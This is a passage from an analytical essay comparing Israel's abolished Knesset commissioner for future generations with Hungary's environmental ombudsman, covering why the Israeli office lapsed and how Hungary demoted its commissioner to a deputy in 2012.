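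The committee approved the bill by four votes to one and noted that it would consider wider powers for the research service before the final readings. Akerman and Grama date the removal of the commissioner's chapter to December 2010, and the notes to the 2021 revival bill also give that year, so Tosi's date of 2011 is probably slightly late. The first two sources don't give the day or the vote count. If December is right, the bill passed all three readings within about five weeks of the committee's vote, although nothing about the office had been urgent in the previous four years.

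### Which explanations fit the record?

The official reason was cost. Itzhaki had found 5 million shekels for the office in the Knesset's budget for the following year. Shoham said the office cost 2.3 million, then about half a million dollars, and had six posts including his own. Nissim Zeev, a Shas member, asked how both figures could be right. Avraham told him to ask the Knesset's officials, and the minutes record no answer. The committee therefore voted without knowing whether the office was expensive, since each post cost more than 800,000 shekels a year by Itzhaki's figure and less than 400,000 by Shoham's.

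Rachlevsky called the cost argument an excuse. That seems too strong for 2006, because Itzik, the Speaker, did care about money. She said she turned down members who asked her for 20,000 or 30,000 shekels for outside advice, and she disliked the commission's salaries and its spending on consultants. But if money had been her main worry, she could have accepted a smaller office with lower pay. Instead, she said nothing justified the commission's existence. By 2010 there was no commissioner to pay, but the Knesset still repealed the law.

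A second explanation is that the commissioner had too much power. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development quotes Teschner, a researcher at the Knesset's own research service, who wrote that members felt the commission had "too much authority to interfere in their work". Little in the debates suggests that this referred to the power of delay. In 2006 nobody on the committee complained about delays, and Yachimovich thought the office had been too weak because members were free to ignore it. In 2010 Shoham offered to surrender the power, but Levin was not interested. He disliked that an official with public standing could tell members what they ought to do.

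Shoham received a lot of press attention, which some politicians resented, and Rachlevsky wondered whether the commission would have survived if he had spoken only to members of the Knesset. He might have achieved less that way. Levin didn't mention the press, but he gave her theory some support. He said that an ordinary adviser talks to a politician in private and the politician then decides, but when a respected public figure gives advice openly, a member who disagrees starts the argument at a disadvantage.

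Rachlevsky also suggested that business groups had felt threatened, because environmental measures at the time seemed to come at the economy's expense. Shoham said similarly in 2010 that the attempt to abolish the commission began after it had backed long-term policies that hurt people with particular interests. Neither named a company or a bill, so this remains a plausible guess.

There is better evidence that the managers of the government's budget were hostile. Gal-On told the committee in 2006 that people in the coalition had strongly disliked the commission's work on the Arrangements Law and on budget transfers. Shoham said, with Itzhaki in the room, that his positions had often clashed with those of the coalition's chairman, especially on the budget. Itzhaki, who proposed the repeal, therefore held the job that the commission had most often made harder, though this does not prove that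 he acted out of resentment.

The most common argument among members was that the commission duplicated the Knesset's research service. David Azoulay of Shas, who chaired the Interior Committee, which handles many of the subjects on the commissioner's list, said that he had hardly ever used the commission but often used the research service. In 2010 Avraham Michaeli, also of Shas, said that the Knesset could not keep two such bodies. These complaints matter because they came from the people the office was supposed to serve. Shoham and Horowitz answered that the service may only present information, and only when a member asks for it. A member has to notice a long-term problem before asking for a paper on it, and the commissioner's post was created because politicians failed to notice such problems. Whether the two bodies overlapped therefore depends on whether one thinks the Knesset needed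 an outside opinion.

Finally, the office had lost its founders. Shoham traced its troubles to the change of government, prime minister and Speaker. The disappearance of Shinui helps to explain why the attempt to abolish the office in 2006 met so little resistance. The commission's remaining defenders came from several parties, none of which had made the office a priority or would have risked much to keep it. Shinui's disappearance does not explain why anyone wanted to abolish the office, and Kopča mentions three earlier repeal bills that had had little chance.

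The 2006 lapse and the 2010 repeal probably had different main causes. In 2006 the Speaker saw little value in the office and could end its work by doing nothing, and cost and duplication gave her respectable reasons. By 2010 money hardly mattered, and Levin and Gafni objected on principle to unelected officials who advise elected ones in public. They only had to repeal a law that no one was using, and might well have failed if the commission had still been working and had recent successes.

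### May an unelected officer speak for the unborn?

Levin's objection deserves an answer because it would apply to any such office, however cheap or well run. His example was Bedouin settlement in the Negev desert. Suppose the research service forecasts that, if nothing changes, the villages will spread over a very large area by 2020. Three members of the Knesset could accept this forecast and still disagree about what would be good. A Bedouin member might call it excellent news, Khenin might look for a balance between the residents' needs and the landscape, and Levin himself would see a danger to the state.

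A commissioner who declares one of these outcomes best for future generations has taken a side. Levin said he had been elected to promote a particular agenda, whereas the commissioner would bring a personal one that no voter had approved. He was happy to argue with Horowitz as an equal, but did not know how to argue with a commissioner, whom he compared to the oracle of Delphi. Michaeli made a similar point about public inquiries led by judges, saying that once the judge has written an opinion, members feel they are "only" members of the Knesset.

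Shoham replied that there is a lot of room between data and an agenda. Someone can point out that a bill will have a consequence nobody has discussed, or that its sponsors have simply extended a past trend, without telling members which values to hold. That is true, and much of his work on the railway's assets and the pension deficit did this. But he also made recommendations, and in one exchange he called bills "correct", then withdrew the word when Levin challenged it.

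Democratic theory offers a more ambitious defence. Kopča cites the political theorist Robert Goodin for the principle that everyone a decision is likely to affect should have a say in it. Laws on pensions or coastlines will affect people not yet born, so a parliament that hears only the living leaves out people with a stake. This is a good reason to give future people a hearing, but a much weaker one for letting any one person speak for them, since they cannot choose, correct or dismiss a representative.

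A better reply draws on the political scientists Ludvig Beckman and Fredrik Uggla, whose work on the legitimacy of an ombudsman for future generations suggests that the officer's authority comes from the present legislature. On this view, the commissioner needs no mandate from the unborn. Parliament wants to hear about long-term effects and has hired someone to make sure that it does. It defines the task, chooses the person and takes every decision itself, so the commissioner, like an auditor, is not a rival to democracy.

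Horowitz argued much the same in 2010. The commission could not compel, punish or decide anything, he said, and it worked under the Knesset's authority. Governments keep a national security council alongside a defence ministry because a second opinion is useful, and nobody thinks it binds the prime minister. Naor Yerushalmi, who led an umbrella group of environmental organisations, compared the commission to a unit that Israeli military intelligence created after the 1973 war to argue against its own prevailing view. He also told Gafni that the Knesset could defend its laws better in court if it could show it had considered the long term.

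This reply answers the claim that a commissioner takes power away from voters. It is less convincing on the commissioner's influence, which bothered Levin most. A former judge who speaks in the name of people's grandchildren will have more influence than his legal powers explain. Still, members of parliament argue every week against auditors, professors and retired generals, some of whom also enjoy more public respect than the members do. A representative can reasonably ask such people to give reasons, but can hardly ask them to keep their opinions private. Levin's worry supports choosing commissioners with less prestige and requiring them to state which values their advice depends on, but it does not show that the Knesset should have had no commissioner.

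The power to delay bills is harder to defend in this way, because a bill with majority support may run out of time without any vote against it. The political theorist Jörg Tremmel would rather give such bodies the right to propose laws. Members can reject a proposal, so the majority keeps control of the outcome and has to decide openly.

Tremmel's alternative would have addressed the complaint about delays in Israel, but probably not Levin's. Drafting a law requires a firmer position on what should happen than asking for three more weeks does. Tremmel also regards the representation of future generations as a fourth branch of government, and Horowitz took care to deny that Israel's commission was one. Members who already felt constrained by the courts might have found a commissioner who proposed his own bills more threatening than one who occasionally asked them to wait.

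### Attempts to bring the office back

Rachlevsky told Kopča that in every parliamentary term since the commission ended, someone, usually a member interested in the environment, had proposed a bill to revive it, but none had found enough support. Miki Haimovich put forward similar bills in the two Knessets elected in 2019 and 2020. On 6 December 2021 Gaby Lasky, Mossi Raz, Alon Tal, Gilad Kariv and Benny Begin introduced another. They belonged to four parties in the governing coalition, from Meretz to the right-wing New Hope, but the government fell the following summer and their bill did not become law.

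The 2021 Knesset bill restores several features of Lapid's original proposal that the coalition of the time had cut. It is drafted as a freestanding law and defines future generations as his proposal did. Under the bill, the commissioner could take up any subject he believed had a considerable effect on future generations. He could also demand information from every minister, without the 2001 law's exceptions for security and foreign relations.

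The sponsors left out the power to delay bills. Committees would have to invite the commissioner to debates on the bills he had flagged, but they would not have to give him reasonable time to prepare. The proposal would also require the explanatory notes of any bill going to its first reading to describe its effect on future generations. Itzik had asked for something like this in 2006, when she said that concern for the future should be built into all legislation and did not need a separate office.

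Other parts of the bill would have made Levin and Gafni more suspicious. The commissioner would need the qualifications of a Supreme Court judge, although Shoham had recommended an ecologist for the next term. The court's president would choose a retired Supreme Court judge to chair the selection panel. The commissioner would serve a single seven-year term and, with no chance of reappointment, would have less reason to please the Speaker.

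Akerman and Grama would move the commission out of the Knesset. They propose a body of experts under the prime minister, with authority to write national programmes for health, education, transport and other fields, and to make ministries carry them out. This would give it far more influence over policy than Shoham had. But it would depend on the support of one politician, who would approve its goals and could lose interest after the next election.

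The 2021 bill would have protected a sitting commissioner quite well. The full Knesset could dismiss him only on a proposal from the House Committee, after a hearing, and with a majority of all its members. The Speaker could also remhim with the committee's consent, but only over a criminal charge or permanent incapacity. However, the bill set no deadline for the Speaker to appoint a successor when a term ended, and it provided a stand-in only when a serving commissioner was temporarily unable to work, so a Speaker could have left the post empty without breaking the law. The 2001 law had contained a deadline and a rule for vacancies.

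## What could Hungary's commissioner do from 2008 to 2011?

Hungary's first commissioner for future generations was in practice an ombudsman for the environment. He had about 35 staff, investigated complaints from the public, and could take polluters and public authorities to court. But he could not overrule anyone himself, and he had nothing like the Israeli commissioner's power of delay.

### Seven years of campaigning

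In the spring of 2000, young activists in Budapest founded Védegylet, or Protect the Future. At one of its meetings, András Lányi suggested giving future generations a spokesperson, according to *Um ombudsman para as gerações futuras* (Gosseries and Jàvor, 2008). László Sólyom then drafted a bill. He had been president of Hungary's Constitutional Court when it ruled in 1994 that the state was not free to let the environment deteriorate.

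Védegylet and other civil groups set up a shadow ombudsman in November 2000, without waiting for parliament to act (Debisso and Szabó 2021, *An Institution for a Sustainable Future*). The shadow office took up environmental cases under the rules of Sólyom's draft and published annual reports, so politicians could see roughly what they were being asked to create.

The parties took a long time to agree. Two members of parliament, Katalin Szili and Gyula Hegyi, introduced the bill in 2001, but it needed a two-thirds majority and lacked enough cross-party support. In 2006 two committees approved a new version, but the parliamentary term ended before the final vote.

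In 2007, Védegylet won over all five parties in parliament. *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (Tóth Ambrusné, 2010), by a legal adviser in the commissioner's office, explains how, drawing on an interview with a former member of Védegylet. The Free Democrats wanted a cheap state and objected to another institution, so parliament abolished the post of deputy civil rights commissioner in exchange. The main opposition party liked the idea of an ombudsman with strong powers to investigate state authorities. The governing party could hardly object, since two of its own members had tabled the original bill.

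The timing also helped. Somebody had leaked a speech in which the prime minister spoke of withholding budget information before the election, and the parties wanted to show they could still cooperate. Védegylet called a press conference straight after the round-table talks, which made it embarrassing for any party to back out.

One member from each party sponsored the final text, the Hungarian Parliament's *Egységes javaslat az állampolgári jogok országgyűlési biztosáról szóló 1993. évi LIX. törvény* (2007). Parliament passed it almost unanimously in November 2007, as an amendment to the 1993 act on ombudsmen.

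The commissioner received about 85 percent of the powers that Védegylet had proposed, but over a narrower range of subjects. Parliament limited the post to the right to a healthy environment, which the constitution already recognised. The original concept had also covered social and children's rights, according to *Novel institutions relating to sustainable development in Hungary* (Baranyai 2008), a presentation by a member of the commissioner's staff. Apart from the commissioner's title, the new chapter of the act mentions future generations only once, in a clause on local plans.

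### Three failed votes

The President of the Republic nominated the commissioner, and parliament elected him by a two-thirds vote of all its members. Sólyom, President since 2005, put forward four candidates between December 2007 and May 2008 without consulting the parties, and parliament rejected the first three.

One candidate was Boldizsár Nagy, a lawyer who had helped to draft the 2001 bill. The Hungarian Parliament's *állásfoglalása az állampolgári jogok országgyűlési biztosának megválasztásáról* (2007) records that the human rights committee backed him by 16 votes to none. However, he did not get a two-thirds majority in the chamber. Ágnes Bogdányiné Mészáros had less support even in committee, with ten votes for her, two against and seven abstentions, according to the Hungarian Parliament's *állásfoglalása a jövő nemzedékek országgyűlési biztosának megválasztásáról* (2008).

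The parties blamed the lack of consultation, which is believable because they had just voted for the office almost unanimously and were treating Sólyom's other nominees in much the same way. In June 2007 they had turned down his first choice for civil rights commissioner, László Majtényi, according to the Parliamentary Commissioner for Civil Rights (2008). The data protection post had no elected holder from December 2007 until September 2008, according to Máté Szabó, who stood in (Szabó 2018, in *Hungarian Ombudsman Institution*). The quarrel seems to have been about who chose ombudsmen and to have had little to do with future generations.

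On 26 May 2008 parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as commissioner. *The End of a New Hope* (Kiss, 2012) reports that he had co-founded EMLA, a Hungarian association for environmental law, and that he resigned in August 2012, eight months after the commissioner's post became a deputy's.

### One of four independent commissioners

Fülöp joined three other parliamentary commissioners, who covered civil rights, data protection, and national and ethnic minorities. All four reported only to parliament. They shared an administrative office, but Fülöp hired and dismissed his own staff and chose which cases to pursue.

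The commissioner served a six-year term, two years longer than parliament's, and could stand for re-election once. Parliament could remove him early only by a two-thirds vote and on narrow grounds, such as a criminal conviction or more than 90 days' neglect of his duties. He had to submit an annual report, but he could stay in office if parliament did not accept it. Candidates needed a law degree and expertise in environmental law, and could not have held political office or worked for a party in the previous four years.

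By the end of 2008 the commissioner had a full staff of 35, including 19 lawyers, two economists, two biologists, an engineer, a climate expert and a doctor. Shoham's office had six posts by the end. The Hungarian office received 266.8 million forints from the state budget in 2009 and 259.2 million in 2010, a little under a million euros a year. Tóth Ambrusné thought this budget adequate.

### Which powers were binding?

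*Act LIX of 1993 on the Parliamentary Commissioner for Civil Rights*, as amended in 2007, set out the commissioner's main powers. Most of them obliged someone to answer or reconsider, but left the decision to an authority or a court.

| What the commissioner could do | What the other side had to do | Who decided in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a remedy | Give a proper reply within 30 days | The recipient |
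| Demand information, documents or access to a site | Cooperate | A Budapest court, if anyone refused |
| Call on a polluter to stop and repair the damage | Report back within 30 days, or within 5 if he asked | A court, if he was not satisfied |
| Ask an authority to suspend its decision | Consider the request | The authority |
| Ask a higher authority to review a final decision | Carry out the review within 30 days | A court, if he pursued the matter |
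| Comment on a draft law | Consult him | The ministry or parliament |
| Challenge a law as unconstitutional | Defend the law | The Constitutional Court |

Anyone could complain to the commissioner free of charge. In most cases the person first had to use up any appeals within the administration, then complain within a year of the final decision. He could not investigate a decision that was already before a court, although he could join the lawsuit. He could also open an investigation without a complaint.

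A team of lawyers and scientists drew up a plan for each investigation, visited the site in major cases and spoke to residents and officials. They then sent a draft statement to everyone involved and revised it in response to comments. This was slow, but an authority that had answered the draft could not easily dismiss the final version as uninformed.

His right to information was much stronger than Shoham's. It covered private companies as well as public bodies, and nobody could refuse him by citing business or state secrets. He could enter any property where an activity threatened irreversible damage to the environment, if he had no other way to establish the facts. If somebody refused to cooperate, he could go to the Budapest court, which had to rule within eight days and whose order could not be appealed. Even so, the minister in charge of the Prime Minister's Office withheld documents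 about the sale of Hungary's emission rights despite repeated requests.

Under the act, Fülöp could only ask for a harmful decision to be suspended, though accounts of the office often credit him with the power to suspend it himself, and his own staff sometimes described it that way. If an authority wanted to carry out a decision while an appeal was pending, and he thought the decision unlawful and the damage irreparable, he could ask the authority to wait. Once a decision was final, he could demand a review by the next higher authority and request a suspension at the same time. If the higher authority disagreed with him or missed its deadline, he had 30 days to go to court.

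He could also act against private polluters, which is unusual for an ombudsman. If a polluter ignored his call to stop, he could ask a court to ban the activity and order the polluter to repair the damage. If a polluter damaged public property and the body managing it did not claim compensation, he could sue for the money on the state's behalf. Parliament said it granted these extra powers because delay in environmental cases can cause irreversible damage.

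The commissioner rarely went to court. By July 2010 he had joined three administrative lawsuits and one civil lawsuit, and had started one of his own (Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, 2010). Many complainants asked him to join their lawsuits, but he usually had to refuse because he understood the power to be reserved for exceptional cases (Fülöp, 2010, *A jövő nemzedékek országgyűlési biztosának beszámolója*).

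Ministries had to consult the commissioner about any draft law that affected the environment. He could propose laws, address parliamentary committees and speak in the full chamber, though he had not spoken there by early 2010. The act also gave him a part in preparing Hungary's position in European Union negotiations, which mattered because 80 to 90 percent of Hungarian environmental law came from the Union. However, the government never sent him the documents.

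### From complaint to outcome: the radar at Pécs

The Ministry of Defence wanted to build a military radar on Tubes, a hill above Pécs, a city of 160,000 people. Residents worried about radiation. The city and local civil groups had already sued to overturn the building permit before Fülöp's office existed. One of the first complaints he received in 2008 was about this dispute.

The commissioner could not open an ordinary investigation because the permit was already before a court, so he joined the lawsuit on the plaintiffs' side at their request. He told Johnson and Asquith in an interview that his office sent the court four long letters of argument over the following months.

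The plaintiffs had mainly worried about radiation, whose long-term effects were hard to prove. The commissioner's staff drew attention to the drinking water, since the site lay in the protected zone around one of the city's sources, in porous limestone that lets pollution through easily. They found that the radar station could not have proper sewerage, that it would store substances dangerous to the water, and that the builders planned to use explosives.

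During the case, the ministry voluntarily gave up the project, then announced that it wanted to build after all, and the city closed the road up the hill. The Budapest court eventually ruled for the ministry. It held that a special military regulation, which allowed exceptions to the building rules, also overrode the rules protecting water sources.

Fülöp then took the case to the Supreme Court through an extraordinary appeal. By July 2010 the court had annulled the permit. The ministry could in principle have applied for a new one, but the defence minister said the radar would not go on Tubes.

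A recommendation alone would probably not have achieved this success. Credit also belongs to the city and the civil groups, which had started the case, and to the residents, who had protested for years. Fülöp does not explain which argument persuaded the Supreme Court, so his part in the result is hard to measure. His clearest contributions were the evidence about the water and the decision to appeal after the first defeat.

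Fülöp had less success in court with a similar effort at Szerencs, near the Tokaj wine region. Investors planned a 50-megawatt straw-burning power plant there, with lorries making 200 round trips a day to bring straw from up to 80 kilometres away. Fülöp found that no authority had assessed how the plant would affect a World Heritage landscape. The supervising authority rejected his recommendations and he lost the lawsuit, which then went to the Supreme Court. By late 2010 the plant's financial backers seemed to have withdrawn anyway. The investigation also helped revive work on a World Heritage Act, and the culture ministry invited his office to help draft it.

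### What people complained about

The office received 422 complaints between its opening and the end of 2009. It began 271 investigations and finished 97, leaving 174 open. It issued statements in 37 cases, and in 26 it found that an authority or someone else had violated or endangered the right to a healthy environment. Tóth Ambrusné acknowledged a substantial backlog, which she attributed to the work of setting up a new office.

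Other figures are higher. Johnson and Asquith report 600 complaints in 14 months, and a press release from the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD 2014) quotes Fülöp as saying he received more than 1,000. These totals may include enquiries that never became formal cases. The annual report is the safer source, and its count of investigations fits the roughly 200 substantial cases a year that Fülöp later mentioned to Lotherington.

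Most of the complaints were about local land-use plans and noise. Fülöp told a committee of the Hungarian Parliament that planning was again the largest group in 2011. He considered these plans the root of most local conflicts because they determine where a town will build and which green areas it will lose. A bad plan can outlast the council that adopted it, so planning was a sensible focus for a future-generations commissioner.

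It is harder to see how a man's complaint about noise from a playground across the road, in the village of Heréd, concerned people not yet born. An office that relies on complaints will mostly hear from people about their own surroundings. Fülöp thought that protecting today's environment largely served later generations too, and that local communities were good at filtering out short-sighted interests when they could debate a project openly. Open debate may work that way for a new motorway or a polluting factory, but a community can also agree on something that suits everyone now and harms later generations.

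Some of Fülöp's staff did research that no complaint would have prompted. They calculated how much greenhouse gas Hungary could emit between 2000 and 2049, and they studied more than 30 villages and towns that were trying to live sustainably. Before the 2010 election, Fülöp asked the parties to commit to cutting emissions by 80 percent by 2050.

### How often authorities listened

The two versions of the first annual report differ on how authorities responded to the commissioner's findings. In the full Hungarian text of February 2010, Fülöp wrote that authorities disagreed with most of his findings against them and would not change their practice. The English summary, published in July, gives a success rate of about half. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because there were only 26 findings and a few replies could move the rate above or below half.

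Fülöp did best with local councils. By early 2010 he had commented on more than 30 local plans, and he reported success in most of the cases where he could already judge the effect. One district of Budapest wanted to allow denser building beside a crowded motorway, where noise and air pollution were already near the legal limits. The district agreed to study the environmental effects first and then reconsider the plan. The council of Páty refused to give up plans for a golf course, a hotel and at least 1,400 homes on land that was supposed to separate two settlements, and Fülöp prepared to go to the Constitutional Court.

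Opposition was strongest when a lot of money was at stake, and developers and councils then tended to dispute the commissioner's right to investigate. Some of the costs they feared were real. He joined a lawsuit against a metal works in northern Hungary whose brown smoke spread over a village. The first court to hear the case banned the plant from operating, and its workers demonstrated because they expected to lose their jobs. The judgment was still open to appeal in early 2010.

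### How much influence did he have on laws?

By the end of 2009 the office had received 119 government proposals and taken part in 81 consultations on draft laws. It had also proposed 17 new laws or amendments and brought one case to the Constitutional Court. Fülöp believed that he had improved at least two dozen important pieces of environmental legislation. However, CONVERGE, a research project on ecological limits and equity, concluded that the office had investigated a great many cases but had only a "limited impact" on legislation to protect future generations. It noted that the office was still very young.

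The individual bills give some support to both views. The ministry responsible for a new forestry bill did not send it to the commissioner, so he took his objections to parliament's environment committee, and several members tabled amendments identical to his comments. The final act had stronger rules on public participation and on logging in nature reserves. He also helped to stop a change that would have made it harder to gain legal standing in administrative cases, but he needed the support of the President, the Speaker, the environment committee, the other three ombudsmen and several civil groups.

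Even with strong allies, Fülöp did not always prevail in parliament. One bill allowed authorities to exempt companies from having to pump used thermal water back underground. The environment committee unanimously agreed with Fülöp that this was a step backwards, and Sólyom vetoed the bill, but parliament passed it anyway. In another case, parliament adopted an amendment Fülöp wanted on farming in the Tisza flood plain, then undid part of it with a last-minute second amendment.

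The 2010 budget was the commissioner's clearest failure. He wanted the government to phase out subsidies for polluting activities, lower taxes on labour and spend more on insulating buildings. He issued a statement, wrote to the prime minister and held a conference with the British embassy. He accepted afterwards that none of this had influenced the budget. The only related success he could cite was state funding for the gene banks that preserve Hungary's crop varieties.

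Ministries were generally more willing to accept Fülöp's corrections than his priorities. For example, when they replaced licences with simple notifications in several fields, they accepted his technical comments on the drafts but kept the new system. He changed a good number of clauses, often useful ones, but rarely changed the government's aims, so the count of two dozen laws is compatible with CONVERGE's judgement.

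## Why did Hungary make the commissioner a deputy in 2012?

The government argued that the separate ombudsmen had overlapping staffs, and that a single office would protect rights better and more cheaply. There was some truth in this, but it doesn't explain why the official responsible for future generations lost the right to open an investigation. The same parliament also weakened other independent watchdogs at about the same time.

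### A majority that could act alone

In 2007 the government needed opposition votes to create the commissioner's post, because it was well short of two-thirds of the seats. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's conservative party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally, KDNP, won 263 of the 386 seats with about 53 percent of the list vote. They needed 258 to change the constitution without opposition votes.

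Hungary's governing coalition amended the old constitution about ten times and then replaced it. Coalition members tabled the new one, the Fundamental Law, on 14 March 2011. Parliament adopted it five weeks later, on 18 April, by 262 votes to 44, with the votes in favour coming from the coalition. The Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises European states, criticised the tight timetable and the limited room for debate in its *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011). The Hungarian Helsinki Committee wrote in *The case of the Hungarian Government with the Venice Commission* (2011) that there was no meaningful debate in Hungary on that opinion either.

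### What the new constitution kept

Article 30 of the Fundamental Law replaced the separate commissioners with a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, who would have two deputies, one for future generations and one for Hungary's national minorities. Data protection went to a new authority outside the ombudsman's office.

The Fundamental Law itself provided well for future generations. The Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *The Role of the Ombudsman* quotes a clause that makes farmland, forests, drinking water, native species and cultural assets part of the nation's common heritage, which everyone must preserve for future generations. Fülöp's staff had helped to draft the passages on future generations, and he published a statement welcoming them on 25 April 2011, the day the President signed the law. A year later he still called them unique in the world, although the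 same law had ended his independence.

The deputy's post seems to have been a concession. Fülöp told Lotherington there had been an "attempt to totally eradicate the Office", which hundreds of civil groups, religious organisations and some political forces had prevented. Andor Nagy, a Christian Democrat, said he had done a good deal to get future generations into the constitution and had gone as far as he could. The two accounts are consistent, though neither man described the earlier plan.

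The Hungarian Parliament settled the details in July 2011 in *Act CXI of 2011* (2011), which took effect with the Fundamental Law on 1 January 2012. Under section 3, the deputy monitors how the state enforces the interests of future generations and regularly informs the Commissioner. Benedek Jávor, of the green party LMP, chaired parliament's committee on sustainable development. He saw a contradiction, because the constitution gave the deputies the task of protecting these interests but the act gave them hardly any powers of their own.

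### The post before and after

| | Until the end of 2011 | From January 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Who nominates? | The President of the Republic | The Commissioner for Fundamental Rights |
| Who elects? | Parliament, by two-thirds | Parliament, by two-thirds |
| Who controls the staff? | The future-generations commissioner | The Commissioner and his secretary-general, though the deputy chooses a small team |
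| Who controls the budget? | The future-generations commissioner | The Commissioner |
| Who may investigate? | The future-generations commissioner | The Commissioner; the deputy may ask for an investigation and take part |
| Who may address the Constitutional Court? | The future-generations commissioner | The Commissioner; the deputy may propose it |
| Who signs recommendations? | The future-generations commissioner | The Commissioner; the deputy helps to prepare them |

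Parliament still votes on the deputies, but the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights now nominates them, according to the Commissioner's Office. A deputy who hopes for a second term therefore has to stay on good terms with the Commissioner.

According to the office's description of the post, the deputy may "initiate" investigations and interventions in environmental court cases. Jávor said the deputy had no independent right to start an investigation and little independent right to issue statements. Both accounts are correct if initiating a case means asking the Commissioner to take it. A deputy might hardly notice this limit under a sympathetic Commissioner, but he cannot pursue a case that the Commissioner would rather leave alone.

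The merger expanded some powers but gave them to the Commissioner. He could now investigate private organisations in any field, though only in exceptional cases. Civil groups that had previously petitioned the Constitutional Court themselves now had to ask him to do it. The ombudsman's office as a whole may well have become more powerful in 2012, even though its representative for future generations became much weaker.

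### Did the staff really fall to four?

CONVERGE reports that the office went from about 40 people to four. The first figure is slightly high, but the second is plausible. In November 2011, Krisztián Gáva, the justice ministry's deputy state secretary for public law, told Jávor's committee that the act guaranteed each deputy a staff but did not fix its size. He said the staff could be as small as two and should not grow into another parallel office (Hungarian Parliament, *Jegyzőkönyv* [minutes], 2011).

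On 2 January 2012, the day after the new rules took effect, the Commissioner, Máté Szabó, dismissed 14 of Fülöp's immediate staff. Szabó had been commissioner for civil rights since 2007 and now ran the merged office. Five environmental organisations protested in a joint statement, MME's *Erős zöld ombudsmant!* ("A strong green ombudsman!", 2012). They said that the staff had received an email at nine in the morning telling them, without any real explanation, to leave for good by four in the afternoon. They also said that one of those dismissed was among the country's best environmental lawyers.

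The drop to four staff does not mean that nine-tenths of the work stopped, because the figure counts only the people who worked directly for the deputy. If Fülöp still had about 35 staff at the end of 2011, some 17 were neither dismissed that day nor kept on his team, and at least some of them presumably moved to other departments. Barnabás Hajas, a department head in the merged office, said in May 2012 that its shared staff had taken over all pending cases and had already produced several reports on future generations.

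The 14 dismissals alone cut the staff of Fülöp's office by about 40 percent in a day. In November, Máté Szabó had forecast a turnover of 15 to 20 percent across the whole organisation of about 200 people. A lack of money does not explain the dismissals well, because the draft budget for 2012 gave the merged office roughly what the separate offices had received in total the year before. Jávor had pointed this out in November and concluded that large-scale dismissals were unnecessary.

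### Fülöp's last report and resignation

On 22 May 2012 Fülöp presented his office's work for 2011, its last year of independence, to the same committee. According to the minutes, the Hungarian Parliament's *Jegyzőkönyv* (2012), he said that about 20 people used to write the annual report while he assigned the tasks, but that he was now writing the full version, of about 400 pages, alone. He did not know whether there would be money to print it. The official report on all the ombudsmen gave his office 28 of its 346 pages. Katalin Szili, who had co-sponsored the 2001 bill, was surprised to find a year of independent work treated as an annex.

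Fülöp spoke of the "elimination" of his old office, but he also said the matter was not black and white, because some work for future generations continued at a very different level. He had been in no hurry to tell anyone abroad, because campaigners were using Hungary as their model ahead of Rio+20, the United Nations summit on sustainable development. The summit's draft declaration at that point recommended ombudsmen for future generations both globally and in individual countries, and he thought it would look very bad if somebody announced that Hungary had abolished its own.

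Fülöp resigned on 29 August, with effect from 1 September. The International Ombudsman Institute's notice, *Deputy Commissioner leaves Office*, gives no reason. Kiss reported the same day that Fülöp, "in his own words", was "no longer able to perform its constitutional duties". He blamed the government for not enacting the necessary legislation or providing the practical means, although it was Máté Szabó who had dismissed his staff.

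Nagy had told the committee in November that having Fülöp stay on was a kind of personal guarantee that protection would not weaken. Fülöp stayed for eight months. In October, Parliament elected his successor, Marcel Szabó, by 335 votes to 6, according to the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *Parliament has elected Dr. Marcel Szabó Deputy Ombudsman*.

### The case for a single ombudsman

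Máté Szabó had the best evidence for the merger, because he had worked in the old system. He told the committee that State Audit Office reports had found serious overlaps. One unit of 17 people had a four-person international department with its own head, while the commissioners' shared central services were almost empty. (The unit was almost certainly not Fülöp's, which was about twice that size.) The commissioners had never agreed on common operating rules, and some office heads forbade their staff to talk to colleagues in the other offices.

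Consultants had described the problems two years earlier, but according to Máté Szabó, the commissioners listened and changed nothing. This makes it harder to argue that they could have solved the problem by cooperating voluntarily.

He also objected in principle that Parliament had not given children or homeless people a commissioner, though their rights mattered just as much. If every right had its own officer, he said, Hungary would become a land of "101 little commissioners", a play on the Hungarian title of *101 Dalmatians*. He argued that ombudsman systems that worked had one head, with specialised deputies where necessary. Gáva added that when two rights conflict, a single ombudsman can weigh them against each other, much as a constitutional court does.

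That is a reasonable way to handle most rights, but it suits future generations less well because they cannot bring complaints themselves. The Commissioner can weigh their interests against other people's inside the merged office, and outsiders may never learn what the deputy wanted.

The Venice Commission did not object to a single ombudsman as such. It thought states should have wide discretion here, and in 2007 it had advised Kazakhstan to put specialised work under a deputy or a department, which could benefit from the general ombudsman's standing. But it wanted Hungary to ensure that the reorganisation did not lower existing guarantees or weaken the country's checks and balances. It named the guarantees for minorities, personal data and public information but did not mention the environment or future generations, so only its more general warning covered Fülöp's office.

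Jávor, citing the Constitutional Court's 1994 ruling, likewise asked how the new system would keep environmental protection from weakening. Máté Szabó called the idea of a measurable level of protection laughable, since nobody could say that it had risen or fallen by 25 percent by 2013. He was right that no one could put a percentage on it, but the change still weakened protection, because the official could no longer open a case on his own authority.

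The claim that the merger would make the office more efficient also had weaknesses, some of which Máté Szabó himself described. He expected efficiency to fall at first, and said the office would probably be unable to receive complainants briefly in January. The act had no transitional period, so the separate commissioners kept their full powers and budgets until 31 December. He compared this to buying a flat and not being allowed to send in the builders until moving day. Attila Péterfalvi, the official who had planned the reorganisation, was also about to leave for another job. A government mainly concerned with efficiency would probably have allowed a few months for the handover.

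More importantly, parliament could have merged the international departments and written common rules without changing the commissioners' powers. Duplication is a good reason to share staff, but it has little to do with who may bring cases to the Constitutional Court.

### The Fiscal Council loses its analysts

A year before the merger, parliament had dealt with another body that was supposed to look beyond the next election, the Fiscal Council, which examined the state budget and published its opinion. Its first three members began nine-year terms in February 2009, and several dozen analysts worked for them. According to WordDisk's encyclopedia article *Fiscal council of Hungary*, the council's mandate referred explicitly to "justice between present and future generations".

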